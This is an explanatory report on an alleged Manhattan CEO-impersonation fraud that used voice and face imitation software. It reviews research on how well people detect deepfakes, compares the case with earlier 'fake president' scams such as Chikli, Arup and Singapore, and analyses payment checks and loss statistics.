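The U.S. Department of Justice's press release attributes the fraud to "super intelligence", or "SI". The term comes from an order by President Donald Trump and does not indicate how advanced the group's software was. In late September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Goudsward, 2026) describes an October 6 memo that passed the instruction on to Justice Department staff. Prosecutors announced the Manhattan charges a month later.

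Giella reports that Trump's order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the order did not create a new category of technology. The law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, a definition broad enough to include an email spam filter.

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. The word has had that meaning for decades, mostly in discussions of whether people could control such a system. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the government's use of the term more aspirational than accurate. Nothing in the Manhattan allegations involves such an intellect. People allegedly chose the targets, wrote the script, moved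 the money and used software to change how they sounded and looked.

News organizations therefore had good reason to translate the phrase. When ABC News reported a statement by McDonald, the U.S. Attorney, it replaced "SI technology" with "AI technology" and left the new words outside the quotation marks. The radio station WCBM kept "Superintelligence" in its headline, which could lead readers to think the defendants had something far more powerful than a voice imitator.

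According to Brinsa, the indictment itself uses the term "artificial intelligence". One possible reason is that the police arrested all three men before Trump signed the order, so prosecutors had probably drafted much of the case by then. Brinsa cites the document as "S3", the Manhattan court's label for a third superseding indictment, but the published accounts do not give its date. The Justice Department's memo also left some discretion, because it extended the new term to court filings only "when appropriate".

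Other agencies have also mixed the terms. Giella found that the Department of Energy had announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence," and half of the 12 listed projects had "AI" in their names. The different wording in the press release and the indictment doesn't indicate that prosecutors were describing two technologies.

### How software imitates a voice or a face

Voice cloning uses a computer to produce speech that sounds like a particular person. Developers train a model on recordings of many speakers until it can process the words separately from the speaker's voice. Given a sample of a new voice, the software reduces its distinctive qualities, such as pitch and resonance, to a set of numbers. It can then use those numbers to generate sentences the person never spoke, in a matching voice. The sample can be short because the model already contains information about how people speak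 in general.

Live voice conversion changes a speaker's voice into another person's while the speaker talks. The software processes the speech a fraction of a second at a time and regenerates it in the target's voice. It keeps the words, the timing and much of the delivery, including the emphasis and often some of the accent. A converted voice can therefore sound human but still be a poor imitation of the target, for example if a chief executive who normally speaks in short, blunt sentences suddenly becomes chatty.

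Voice conversion software can usually produce a better sound if it waits for more speech before producing any, because it has more context, but waiting also increases the delay. A small delay is easy to overlook because ordinary phone and video calls have delays too.

Face replacement works similarly. For each frame of video, the software finds the speaker's face, works out its expression and the angle of the head, then generates the target's face in the same position and blends it into the picture. At 30 frames a second, it has to finish a frame about every 33 milliseconds to keep up with the conversation. Quick turns of the head, changes in the light and a hand passing in front of the face have traditionally caused visible errors, but newer systems handle them better, so a lack of errors is only weak evidence that the face is real.

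An impostor who records a message in advance can discard bad attempts and edit the rest, but cannot use it to answer unexpected questions. On a live call, the impostor can respond to anything, but the listener hears every mistake. An impostor can also play a recorded opening, then blame a bad connection and switch to text messages.

The published accounts do not make clear which of these techniques the group allegedly used. Its alleged method would have made any of them easier to use, because the false lawyer handled the longer and more technical conversation.

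### How well people detect cloned voices

An employee on such a call has to judge whether the voice belongs to the person they think it does, and whether it is human at all. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested both judgments. In one task, participants heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was a real voice and the other was an AI clone of it, they said both were the same person about 80 percent of the time. In the other task, participants judged whether a voice was real or made by AI. They correctly identified AI voices only about 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

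The 80 percent figure is more relevant to the alleged calls, because an employee who hears from the boss is more likely to wonder who is speaking than whether the voice is synthetic. But the participants were comparing strangers' voices. Someone who has worked for a chief executive for years knows the voice much better than anyone could from a short clip, and might notice differences that the participants missed.

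*Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine, Rosi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 80 voices, half human and half AI-generated. Some of the AI voices were clones of real people, and the others did not copy anyone in particular. Listeners judged 58 percent of the clones to be human, compared with 62 percent of the real voices and 41 percent of the other AI voices. The paper concludes that clones can sound as real as human voices.

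Listeners in this experiment also mistook 38 percent of the real voices for AI. They suspected real voices almost as often as clones, so their errors didn't come simply from trusting everything they heard. They also rated the AI voices as more dominant than the human ones, which could help someone imitating a chief executive.

Both experiments date from the period of the alleged fraud, so they are a reasonable guide to how good voice cloning was at the time. But they used prepared clips, and live voice conversion may have sounded worse.

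### How well people detect false faces and video

Seeing a speaker as well as hearing them appears to make a fake only modestly easier to detect. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards, Barkoff and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,276 people to distinguish real from synthetic images, audio, video, and video with sound. On average, they were right close to 50 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce. They did somewhat better with both sound and picture than with only one. If that also holds on live calls, a fraudster with a good voice clone takes an extra risk by turning on the camera, which might be why the group allegedly imitated faces only some of the time.

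Participants who knew more about synthetic media did not do significantly better. This is discouraging for companies that hope to protect themselves by showing staff examples of deepfakes, although knowing about synthetic media is different from practicing the task.

Diel, Lalgi, Schröter and colleagues (2024) found similar results in *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes*, which combined 56 papers. People's average accuracy was about 56 percent overall and about 57 percent for video. The margin of error for the overall figure included 50 percent, so the researchers could not rule out that people were guessing. Many of the papers tested older software, and newer fakes are probably harder to detect.

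Training can help people spot some kinds of fakes. Gray, Davis, Bunce and colleagues (2025), in *Training Human Super-Recognizers' Detection and Discrimination of AI-Generated Faces*, studied still pictures of people who do not exist. Participants with ordinary face-recognition ability identified only 31 percent of the fake faces, which is worse than guessing. After about five minutes of training on common errors in such pictures, a comparable group identified 51 percent. Among people with exceptional ability, the figure was 41 percent without training and 64 percent with it.

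This experiment has only limited relevance to the Manhattan case. An employee on a video call sees a moving face and already knows whose face to expect. Knowing the person could help the employee notice a wrong expression, but it could also make the employee look less closely, because people rarely inspect a face they think they have recognized. Training people to spot the errors of one generation of software may also be of little use against the next.

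### Familiar voices and live calls

*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes Across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used the voices of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, which most Americans know well. In five experiments with 2,215 participants, people distinguished real speeches from invented ones more accurately when they could hear and see the speaker than when they had only a transcript. They relied more on how the speaker talked than on what he said.

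Participants also found fakes with computer-generated speech harder to detect than the same fakes voiced by an actor. This is some evidence that AI gives a fraudster an advantage over a good human mimic, at least when the audience knows the voice. It does not show how large that advantage would be on a phone line, where the sound is poorer and the listener has no recording to replay.

*PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a person who receives a suspicious call ask the caller to do something that live voice-conversion software handles badly, such as whisper. On a deliberately difficult set of recordings of such tasks, half real and half converted, human judges were right 72.6 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose to 84.5 percent when they also had a detection program's assessment. The method is promising for a bank's call centre, but an accounts employee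 may be reluctant to test the chief executive this way.

NCC Group, a British security company, has run tests that more closely resemble the alleged fraud. *Voice Impersonation and DeepFake Vishing in Realtime* (2025) describes how consultants used live voice conversion in authorized tests on real organizations and obtained confidential information from staff. ("Vishing" is fraud by phone call.) The tests are good evidence that the technique can work on people doing their ordinary jobs, but weak evidence of how often it works, because the company did not run them as a controlled experiment and it sells security services.

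Some of the most useful evidence about phone calls comes from a study that involved no AI. In *When Less Is Heard than Meets the Ear*, Fenn, Shintel, Atkins and colleagues (2011) telephoned participants and secretly replaced the experimenter with a different person during the conversation. Participants rarely noticed, but they did so more often when they had been told to listen for a change, so the difference was audible. People in conversation mainly listen to what the other person is saying and do not keep checking the voice.

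### How a call from the boss differs from a laboratory test

Participants in most of these experiments knew that some of what they heard or saw was fake, and often that about half of it was. Their only task was to identify the fakes. An employee on a call with the chief executive has no such warning and is busy trying to understand a request. The unwarned participants in the study by Fenn and colleagues were in a similar position.

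Poor sound quality also helps the fraudster. Traditional phone lines remove the highest and lowest frequencies and internet calls compress the sound, both of which can hide small errors in a clone. People are also used to the boss sounding odd on a bad connection. Participants in an experiment lose nothing by wrongly calling a voice fake, but an employee may have to explain the mistake to the chief executive.

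Other differences favour the employee, who knows the voice and can also interrupt, ask about something that happened last week or notice that the chief executive has never called about a payment before. An impostor who imitates the voice perfectly may still fail such a test. The results for unfamiliar clips therefore cannot show how often the alleged calls would have succeeded. A better experiment would use a live imitation of the participant's own employer, but it would be hard to run without deceiving people at work.

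### What an employee's doubt is worth

Almost all calls from the chief executive are genuine, which makes the false ones hard to pick out even for an employee who listens carefully. Suppose one call in 1,000 is false and an employee detects clones as well as the listeners in the experiment by Lavan and colleagues. That employee would doubt 38 percent of the real calls and 42 percent of the false ones, because the listeners took 58 percent of clones for human.

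Out of 100,000 calls, 100 would be false, and the employee would doubt 42 of them. The employee would also doubt 37,962 of the 99,900 real calls. The share of doubted calls that were really false would be:

42 ÷ (42 + 37,962) ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11 percent

About one in 905 of the calls that the employee doubted would be fake. The chance was already one in 1,000 before the employee listened, so the suspicion would have been almost no evidence of a fake.

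A voice that sounded right would be equally weak evidence. The employee would accept 58 false calls and 61,938 real ones, so about 0.09 percent of the accepted calls would be false, compared with 0.10 percent of all calls.

Employees would surely doubt fewer than 38 percent of their boss's calls, because that rate comes from people who were expecting fakes. But they would then probably miss more of the fake calls. The table compares this result with those of two better listeners. Its figures are based on the assumption that the 72.6 percent accuracy in the study by Mittal and colleagues applies equally to real and fake voices. The third listener is hypothetical and far more accurate than the participants in any of these experiments.

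| Listener | False calls doubted | Real calls doubted | Share of doubted calls that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from Lavan and colleagues | 42% | 38% | 0.11% |
| Accuracy from Mittal and colleagues | 72.6% | 27.4% | 0.26% |
| Invented expert | 90% | 1% | 8.3% |

Even the expert would be wrong about 11 of every 12 calls they doubted. After enough false alarms, most people would stop reporting their doubts, especially if each report meant questioning the chief executive.

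The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption about all calls from the boss, and few of those concern a secret payment to a new account. Among calls that do, the proportion of frauds must be far higher. If half were frauds, then at the rates from Lavan and colleagues, an employee's doubt about the voice would raise the chance of fraud from 50 percent to only about 52.5 percent, and a voice that sounded right would lower it only to about 48 percent. The employee would learn far more from the request than from the voice, so a company would do better to require a call-back check for every such payment than to let employees decide by ear when one is needed.

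## Similar frauds with and without AI

Impostors were phoning companies and posing as the "president" about twenty years before the Manhattan charges, often with a second impostor to support the story. KPMG's *Alert on "Executive Impersonation Fraud"* (2016) describes a kind of fraud that had existed for many years and had surged in the previous 24 months. The impostor usually contacted the accounting department, and the companies lost between several hundred thousand and several million euros.

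The French name for this type of fraud, which doesn't require AI, is *arnaque au président*, the president scam. Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr (2021), the French government's site for victims of cybercrime, uses the term for false payment orders that seem to come from a boss and are sometimes presented as "urgent and confidential". Luxembourg Police's *Fake President scam* adds that the impostor researches the company beforehand, in case the employee asks questions, and usually wants the money sent abroad.

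### Gilbert Chikli and his imitators

The best-known practitioner is Gilbert Chikli, a French-Israeli con artist who has boasted of inventing the method. The Local, reporting on his trial in Paris, said his group targeted 33 banks and businesses in 2005 and 2006, including HSBC, Accenture and the engineering company Alstom. In May 2015 the court sentenced him in his absence to seven years in prison.

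A former director at the bank Crédit Lyonnais told the court that a man had phoned her, said he was the bank's president, and instructed her to obey a secret service agent who would soon contact her. The "agent" said he needed money to break up a criminal network involved in terrorism and money laundering. She handed €1 million to a stranger in the bathroom of a Paris bar.

Much like the false lawyers in the Manhattan case, the false agent gave the employee a respectable reason for a strange order and a reason to keep quiet about it. The prosecutor said Chikli validated employees by telling them he had chosen them for a mission, and isolated them by forbidding them to tell colleagues or family. Most of the 52 employees he deceived lost their jobs.

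Accounts differ on how much money Chikli took. The Local reports that he obtained €60.5 million, of which the victims or authorities later recovered €52.6 million. CBS News' *Israel's inconsistent crackdown on multinational "fake CEO" scams*, a 2016 Associated Press story, says he took €6.1 million and tried to get more than €70 million. Part of the gap may come from whether recovered money is counted, since €60.5 million minus the recoveries is €7.9 million.

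Others soon copied him. According to the prosecutor, there were 710 such frauds in France between 2010 and 2015, worth €365 million in total, or about €514,000 on average. OCCRP's *EUROPOL* (2018), from a network of investigative journalists, reports arrests over another 24 cases that cost European companies more than €18 million.

Some of these groups were organized much like the alleged Manhattan operation. CBS News reported that Israeli police arrested eight people in 2016 in a case involving an office in Netanya, north of Tel Aviv. Police said that French and Italian speakers phoned companies in those languages, a "creative team" forged emails, signatures and bank statements, and another member handled the accounts and transfers. The group allegedly persuaded an employee of Kia Motors in France to send €462,000.

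Even the video call has a precedent without AI. DW's *France* (2020) describes how, in 2015 and 2016, members of a group led by Chikli wore silicone masks of Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and sat behind an official-looking desk for video calls with wealthy people. The Turkish businessman Inan Kirac wired them $47 million, believing he was paying a ransom for journalists held in Syria. In March 2020 a Paris court sentenced Chikli, who had denied the charges, to 11 years in prison.

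### Sefri-Cime

In late December 2021, fraudsters took almost €38 million, about $40 million, from the Paris property developer Sefri-Cime. Hackread's *Franco-Israeli Gang Linked to $40 Million CEO Scam Busted* names the company and reports that the callers posed as lawyers working for a well-known French accounting firm. Help Net Security's *Authorities break up gang responsible for €38 million CEO fraud* adds that the callers won the chief financial officer's trust before asking for a large, urgent and confidential transfer. The company transferred the money within days. Help Net Security's report closely follows the account by Europol, the European Union's police agency.

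This case suggests that the cloned chief executive may not have been essential to the Manhattan scheme. Published accounts mention no imitation of Sefri-Cime's chief executive. The callers posed as outside advisers, so the finance chief had no familiar voice to compare them with. They still obtained more from one company than prosecutors say the Manhattan group took in total from the six companies whose losses they itemize.

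The victim was also a senior finance officer, who would have known far more about company transactions than a junior accountant, but seniority evidently offers little protection against a false adviser with a plausible deal.

Police arrested six people in France and two in Israel. They seized about €5.1 million from bank accounts in four countries and €350,000 in virtual currencies. The total equals about 14 percent of the Sefri-Cime loss, though some of the money may have come from other victims. The published accounts of the Manhattan case do not link its defendants to this group or to Chikli.

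### Arup

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that the employee received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He then joined a video conference with what looked like that officer and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week.

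Arup has confirmed in general terms that the fraudsters used AI. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* quotes the company as saying that "fake voices and images were used". According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), police said that everyone on the call except the victim was an imitation and that the fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube.

In the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to legislators, the city's security secretary said that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance and that the victim had no real interaction with them. They gave their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment orders by instant message. They could not have answered questions through a prerecorded video, so the call was less sophisticated than many retellings suggest.

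According to Fortune (2024), however, it persuaded an employee who had been suspicious at first. Seeing several apparent colleagues may have helped, because each one seemed to confirm that the others were real. The published accounts mention no fake lawyer, so the fake colleagues were the only people who seemed to back up the request. By the time the employee checked with head office in Britain and discovered the fraud, all the money had gone.

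A smaller case followed in Hong Kong that May. An employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer, joined a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes and transferred almost HK$4 million. Police believe the fraudsters again altered public videos and played them during the meeting.

### Singapore, 2025 and 2026

The closest match to the Manhattan allegations is a fraud on a finance director in Singapore in March 2025. Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) sets out the sequence almost day by day:

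- On March 24, someone posing as the company's chief financial officer contacted him on WhatsApp about a regional restructuring and told him to get in touch with a partner at a law firm. The false lawyer called, stressed the need for confidentiality and had him sign a nondisclosure agreement.
- On March 25, he joined a Zoom meeting with a deepfake of the chief executive, among others.
- On March 26, he sent more than US$499,000 to a company account in Singapore. Most of it then moved on to Hong Kong.
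- On March 27, the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million. He realized what had happened and alerted the bank.

By March 28, police in the two cities had frozen or seized the full amount, which might not have been possible after a delay of another day or two.

These events fall within the period of the alleged Manhattan scheme, and both cases feature a senior executive, a secret deal, a law firm and a nondisclosure agreement. The events show that the combination prosecutors describe could deceive even an experienced finance officer. The similarities are not evidence that the same people were responsible, because the method was already widely known.

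The fake lawyer in Singapore called before the deepfake meeting, whereas the Manhattan employees usually heard from the fake chief executive first. The Singapore finance director had therefore already signed a promise of secrecy when he saw what appeared to be his chief executive. Police mention deepfake technology when describing the meeting but not the lawyer.

In 2026, fraudsters in Singapore used the same method but impersonated the country's leaders instead of a company's. Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a WhatsApp message in which someone posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet invited the victim to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The fabricated conference also seemed to include Singapore's president, Canada's foreign minister and people from the investment company BlackRock.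 Afterwards, a fake lawyer contacted the victim and asked for the money.

Malay Mail (2026) puts the loss at S$4.9 million and reports that the victim had signed a nondisclosure agreement and supplied a copy of his identity card. He discovered the fraud when he became uneasy and contacted the real official.

Police obtained footage of the meeting, which is rare in such cases, and found it fairly crude. The speech did not match the speakers' lips, all the sound came through one account, and the background was distorted. But the deepfake prime minister acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing remarks, so the fraudsters had prepared at least part of the video specifically for the victim.

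This table compares the main cases.

| Case | Person imitated | Channel | Second impostor | How secrecy was imposed | Loss | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crédit Lyonnais, 2005 | Bank president | Phone | Secret agent | Supposed terrorism case | €1 million | Not reported |
| Sefri-Cime, 2021 | Outside lawyers | Not fully reported | None reported | Confidential transfer | Almost €38 million | Not reported |
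| Arup, 2024 | Chief financial officer | Email, video, messages | False colleagues | Secret transaction | HK$200 million | Employee checked with head office |
| Singapore company, 2025 | Chief financial officer and chief executive | WhatsApp, phone, video | Lawyer | Nondisclosure agreement | US$499,000, later recovered | Second request for money |
| Singapore officials, 2026 | Cabinet secretary and prime minister | WhatsApp, video | Lawyer | Nondisclosure agreement | S$4.9 million | Victim contacted the real official |

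All five cases in the table involved secrecy. Three involved a fake lawyer and three involved AI, but only the two Singapore cases involved both.

### Attempts that failed

The gang that defrauded Sefri-Cime had less success with a metalworking company in northeastern France earlier that December. One member posed as the chief executive and persuaded the accountant to make a payment. OCCRP's *Police Dismantle Franco-Israeli Crime Network Behind Theft of €38 Million* reports that about $320,000 went to a Hungarian bank and that the company detected a fraudulent request for another €500,000 a few days later. Hackread mentions only the €500,000.

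Neither OCCRP nor Help Net Security identifies the check that stopped the payment. A phone trace showed that the supposed chief executive had called from Israel, but the two accounts differ on when this was discovered. OCCRP's account suggests that the company's own investigators found out when they flagged the call. In Help Net Security's version, investigators established it only after the company had filed a complaint, so the trace could not have stopped the payment.

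A better-documented check stopped an attempt to defraud the carmaker Ferrari in July 2024. Bloomberg reported that an executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition, supposedly from chief executive Benedetto Vigna, and then a call in a convincing imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller hung up after the executive asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier.

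The question worked because it tested what the caller knew, so a better voice clone would not have helped the fraudster. But a fraudster who had been reading the chief executive's email might have known the answer. Asking the boss such a question also took some nerve, and an employee who rarely speaks to the chief executive may not have one to ask.

The Hong Kong authorities recommend this kind of test, along with asking the person on screen to turn their head. Either would probably have exposed the recorded meeting at Arup. Head-turning is a poorer long-term defence because it depends on a weakness in the software. In the Manhattan case, the New York investment bank's operations department stopped the payment after the employee had been persuaded, so the bank did not depend on such a test.

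### Why call-backs and second approvals fail

A call-back check fails if the number comes from the caller, which an employee may not notice. The employee may take the number from the suspicious email's signature, reply in the same WhatsApp chat, or use a contact record that someone recently changed at the fraudster's request. A faked caller ID is a partial exception, because if it shows the chief executive's real number, a new call to that number will normally reach the real chief executive.

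The Arup employee and the 2026 victim in Singapore both discovered the fraud by contacting the real organization or person, but only after they had paid. Both could have made the same check before paying.

Second approval protects a company when the first employee is completely convinced, provided that the second person examines the request separately. Suppose each of two approvers would accept 20 percent of fraudulent requests. If they judge independently, both will accept only 4 percent:

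0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

Now suppose that, half the time, the second approver simply trusts the first. The share of frauds that get through triples to 12 percent:

0.20 × (0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.12

A secret deal encourages this kind of trust, because the second approver may hear that the details are confidential and that a lawyer has already cleared them. The lawyer may even offer to reassure the second approver. A company can reduce the problem by requiring the second approver to make the call-back, even for confidential transactions.

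Repeated approvals by the same deceived person provide little protection. Arup lost its money through 15 transfers, and any checks on them failed to stop the series. A limit on each payment would have helped only if someone new had to review payments above it or a series of payments just below it.

Several victims discovered the fraud when the criminals asked for more money. This happened to the Singapore finance director, and Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists further payment requests and checking with the person impersonated as the two ways in which victims of the government version found out. A short compulsory delay on first payments to a new account could therefore help, because it gives the fraudsters time to ask for more while the first payment is still in the company's bank, though it would also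 delay some genuine deals.

### How well these checks work in practice

The evidence for payment checks consists mostly of individual cases and a few rough counts. The Paris prosecutor said that nearly 1,000 attempts had failed in France since 2010, against 710 that succeeded. On those figures, about 42 percent of known attempts succeeded:

710 ÷ (710 + 1,000) ≈ 0.42

This is far higher than the illustrative rate of about 1 percent or less for the companies the Manhattan group allegedly targeted, but the two can't be compared. The French count presumably leaves out emails that an employee deleted without telling anyone. It also doesn't show what stopped the failed attempts, which could have been a call-back, a second approver, a bank or an employee's suspicion of the call.

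The case reports show that checking with the real person can expose the fraud, and there is a strong logical reason to expect that it usually will. They do not show how often busy employees call to check. A proper test would compare similar companies with and without a particular check, or send harmless false requests to randomly chosen departments, but the case reports include no such test.

That last problem may be the larger one. Even an effective rule fails if staff waive it for the chief executive, and the fraud is designed to make them want to waive it.

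### The $129 million beside the complaint figures

The alleged $129 million fraud is small compared with total losses from business email compromise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Bust $41m Email Scam Gang* reports losses of nearly $2.4 billion in 2021. In 2024, the year the alleged Manhattan scheme began, victims reported about $2.8 billion in such losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The scheme allegedly lasted about 20 months and so averaged roughly $77 million a year, or about 3 percent of either annual total.

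The comparison gives a fair idea of scale, though it is loose because the $129 million includes money from foreign companies, while American victims file most of the FBI's complaints. If the charges are true, this was one of the larger operations on record, but the great majority of the money lost to business email compromise went to other operations.

The trend does not show an obvious jump caused by AI either. The Associated Press reported in 2016 that fake chief executive frauds had taken $1.8 billion in just over two years by the FBI's count, or less than $1 billion a year. The definitions may differ, but much of the growth to $2.4 billion seems to have come before voice cloning was cheap and easy to use. Between 2021 and 2024, when cloning improved greatly, reported losses rose about 16 percent, roughly in line with American consumer prices. AI could still have increased the number of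 successful frauds while better controls at companies and banks reduced it.

Complaint data leave out a lot. Some companies never report a loss, because they are embarrassed or see no chance of recovering the money, and failed attempts usually leave no loss to count. Victims of voice cloning are also likely to mention AI only if they suspected it. Those who think they heard a talented mimic will report an ordinary impersonation, and other victims may blame AI when the caller used a human voice.

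Figures on deepfake fraud depend heavily on what is counted. In Hong Kong, a legislator asking about deepfakes in June 2024 cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold increase in such scams in the first quarter. The police had recorded only three deepfake fraud cases since they began counting them in 2023, including one from that quarter. The study may have counted something much broader, such as attempts to fool online identity checks.

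Later police figures are no higher. A Hong Kong Government reply gives three deepfake fraud cases for January to November 2024, including online dating fraud. A paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026) reports none among 11,565 technology crimes in the first five months of 2026. Deepfake fraud on companies may be rare there, but the count of zero is doubtful because the tools have become easier to obtain and a victim with no recording can give police little to examine.

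### How much AI added

The older cases show that this kind of fraud does not require AI. Criminals used a mask to obtain $47 million from one man, and callers posing as lawyers took almost €38 million from Sefri-Cime. Both sums exceed the Arup loss and are several times the largest loss itemized in the Manhattan case. Fraudsters were already using secrecy, claims of seniority and a second impostor by 2005.

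AI could still have made the method more convincing. Chikli's targets at large banks may never have spoken to the president, so any confident voice might have worked. A good imitation matters more when the target knows the executive, as a finance director usually does. At Arup, a doubtful employee went ahead after seeing the video. This is the best direct evidence in these cases that AI changed someone's mind, although a forged email or a persuasive phone call might also have overcome his doubts.

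There are good general reasons to think AI made the fraud easier to repeat, but the evidence so far is weaker. Chikli told French television that the work took a "gift of the gab" that people either had or didn't. The Netanya group needed native speakers for each country, and a silicone mask imitates only one person. Software can imitate a different executive for each company, which would suit a group that allegedly targeted thousands of companies. But someone still had to play the lawyer, and prosecutors have not said how many of the calls used AI.

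Measuring AI's effect would require comparing similar frauds with and without it. Suppose human mimics get 10 payments from 1,000 calls, and callers with cloned voices get 15 from 1,000 similar calls. All 15 frauds used AI, but it accounts for only the extra five, or a third of them. If cloning doesn't improve the success rate but lets the same group make 2,000 calls, payments rise from 10 to 20, and AI accounts for half.

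Nobody can calculate either share from the famous cases, because they are famous for their size or novelty. RTHK's *Scams see first drop since 2019* (2026), from Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reports 43,212 deception cases in the city in 2025, with losses of HK$8.1 billion. The average loss was about HK$187,000, and Arup lost more than 1,000 times that. Police also said the fake conference was the first they had encountered, which made it more newsworthy than another false invoice.

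The same selection hides failed attempts. If fraudsters tried a hundred deepfake meetings and 99 employees hung up, the public might hear only about the one that worked. Secrecy appears in every case in the table, but it may also have appeared in most of the attempts that failed. Companies also have a motive to emphasize AI, since losing money to a new technology is less embarrassing than losing it to an unverified phone call.

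Banks and insurers are better placed to answer the question, because they see ordinary losses and some blocked payments. They would need to record whether each attempt involved a cloned voice, a fake lawyer or both, and whether the employee knew the person being imitated. Even then, fraudsters might save their best imitations for the richest targets, which would make AI look more profitable than it is.
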